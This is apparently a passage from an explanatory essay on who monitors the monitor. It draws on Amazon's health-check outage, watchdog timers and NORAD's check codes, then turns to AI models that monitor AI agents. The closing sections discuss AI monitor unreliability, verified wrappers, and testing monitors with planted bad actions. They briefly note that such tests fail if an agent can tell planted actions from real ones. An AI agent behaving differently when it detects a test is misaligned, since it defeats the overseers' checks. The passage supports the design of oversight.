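Health checks caused more trouble later that morning. Amazon's load balancers spread requests over many servers, and a health checker removes any server that fails a test. Because of the earlier failure, new servers were going into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines therefore failed their checks, were removed, passed the next check and returned. This extra work slowed the health checker, and the delays triggered an automatic procedure that removed capacity on a larger scale, leaving some applications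 without enough servers.

Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. They switched this safeguard back on at 2:09 p.m., after the rest of the system had recovered.

Amazon's remedy is to cap the capacity that a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose a service has 30 servers and needs 20 to carry its traffic. If 15 healthy servers fail their checks and the load balancer removes them all, the remaining 15 can handle only three quarters of the requests. With a cap of 10 removals, 20 servers stay in service, which is enough to answer every request.

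The cap does little harm when the servers really are faulty. If 12 of the 30 break and the health checker removes them all, the other 18 can handle 90% of the traffic. With the cap, 20 servers stay in service, 2 of them broken, and 90% of requests still succeed. The same share of requests succeeds with or without the cap for any number of broken servers, as long as the cap equals the spare capacity. A higher cap would let false alarms remove servers that the service needs, and a lower one would keep broken servers running unnecessarily.

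The calculation assumes that a broken server gives no answer. If it gives wrong answers, such as an incorrect bank balance, keeping it in service may be much worse than losing capacity. Spare capacity also changes with traffic, so a cap that suits the night may be too high at noon. And a cap on one automatic action does not limit others. In the same outage, failed health checks led to the shutdown of servers behind Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, when it was hard to start replacements.

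Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account information began to return invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Engineers had designed the site to let customers in if this program did not respond properly, but they had not prepared for an answer that looked normal but was wrong.

### Who monitors the monitor

Most of these remedies add another program, which can also fail, as NORAD's new check on outgoing messages did within three days. Something also has to monitor the heartbeat, and somebody has to validate the validator. It may therefore seem that every monitor needs another, without end.

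A chain of monitors can end if each monitor is much simpler than the system it watches. FirstEnergy's control system had four million lines of code. A program that checks for its heartbeat signal needs perhaps a few dozen, and the watchdog timer that checks this program can be a small electronic counter. A 16-bit counter holds one of 65,536 values, and at each tick it either receives a reset signal or doesn't. A tester that checks a million cases a second can go through all 131,072 combinations in about 0.13 seconds.

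A complete test shows that the design is right, but a correctly designed chip can still wear out, as NORAD's did. Suppose a timer fails silently once in 100 years on average, and an engineer tests it every month. Each failure goes unnoticed for about half a month, so the timer is out of order about 1/2,400 of the time. If the alarm program it guards stalls once a year, the two failures coincide about once in 2,400 years. With daily tests, they coincide about once in 73,000 years. Another monitor would add very little, provided that nothing disables the program and the timer together. If both depend on one power supply that fails every ten years, they will fail together about once in ten years, far more often than in either estimate.

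Another way to end the chain is to make the last component fail closed, as air brakes on a train do. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so a leak, a broken hose or a separated carriage applies them. Nobody has to watch for these failures, because each one stops the train. This approach works only where stopping is safe, which rules out an electricity grid or an aircraft in flight.

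A system that checks other monitors also needs people to maintain it. Meta's MonMon tests the rest of the company's monitoring, but for a time it depended on the goodwill of various teams, and Meta only later began to set up a dedicated group for it. Bainbridge's question of who will notice when the alarm itself stops working is therefore organisational as well as technical.

Simple components can check whether a message was altered in transit, as well as whether a program is running. NORAD began adding a check code to its messages, a number that the sender calculates from the contents and the receiver calculates again. If a faulty chip changes a digit in between, the two numbers almost always differ. But neither a check code nor a watchdog timer can show whether a warning is true, and a false warning transmitted without errors would still have a valid code.

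### When the monitor is an AI model

This problem is much harder when the monitor is an AI model. If it classifies an agent's email to a customer as not misleading, checking that classification is about as difficult as judging the email, and seems to require another monitor of the same kind. Nobody can test such a model on every possible input either, because a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms.

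In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that AI monitors have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise, which creates "a potential regress". Rule-based monitors can offer formal guarantees, but they cover few unforeseen failures. Rabanser and colleagues see a key challenge in designing monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's.

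Their experiments show how unreliable agents can be. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times each, in customer service and general research. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. All the models had low to modest scores, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly.

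Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that carry out tasks, not monitors, whose job is often narrower. They raise the regress as a question for future research. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026, and later ones may do better. Still, a monitor built from a similar model could plausibly approve an action on one reading and reject it on the next.

Random inconsistency is the easier part of the problem, because repetition reduces it. Suppose a monitor catches each bad action with probability 0.8 and wrongly flags each good one with probability 0.01. If it judges every action three times and the majority decides, it catches about 90% of bad actions and flags only 0.03% of good ones. But if it always misses the same 20% of bad actions, repetition won't catch any more of them, and neither will adding a second model that misses the same ones.

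A partial solution is to put simple, testable components around the AI monitor. Rabanser and colleagues suggest studying such "verified wrappers" for agents, and the same idea can apply to monitors. A small program can hold every payment until the AI monitor has returned a valid verdict, refuse payments above a fixed limit whatever the verdict, and alert a person if the monitor doesn't respond in time. It could also cap how many agents the monitor may stop in an hour without human approval, so that a faulty monitor can't shut down a whole company. Engineers can test this program thoroughly, but it can't guarantee that the monitor's verdicts are right.

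To know how often a monitor makes mistakes, a company has to test it, for example by regularly planting bad actions among the real ones, as MonMon does with artificial data. If the monitor catches 3,000 planted actions in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 bad actions of that kind. The company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and the result could be meaningless if the agent can tell planted actions from real ones. Someone also has to decide which planted actions count as bad. If another AI model decides, its mistakes can hide the monitor's, so people have to check at least a sample of the cases.
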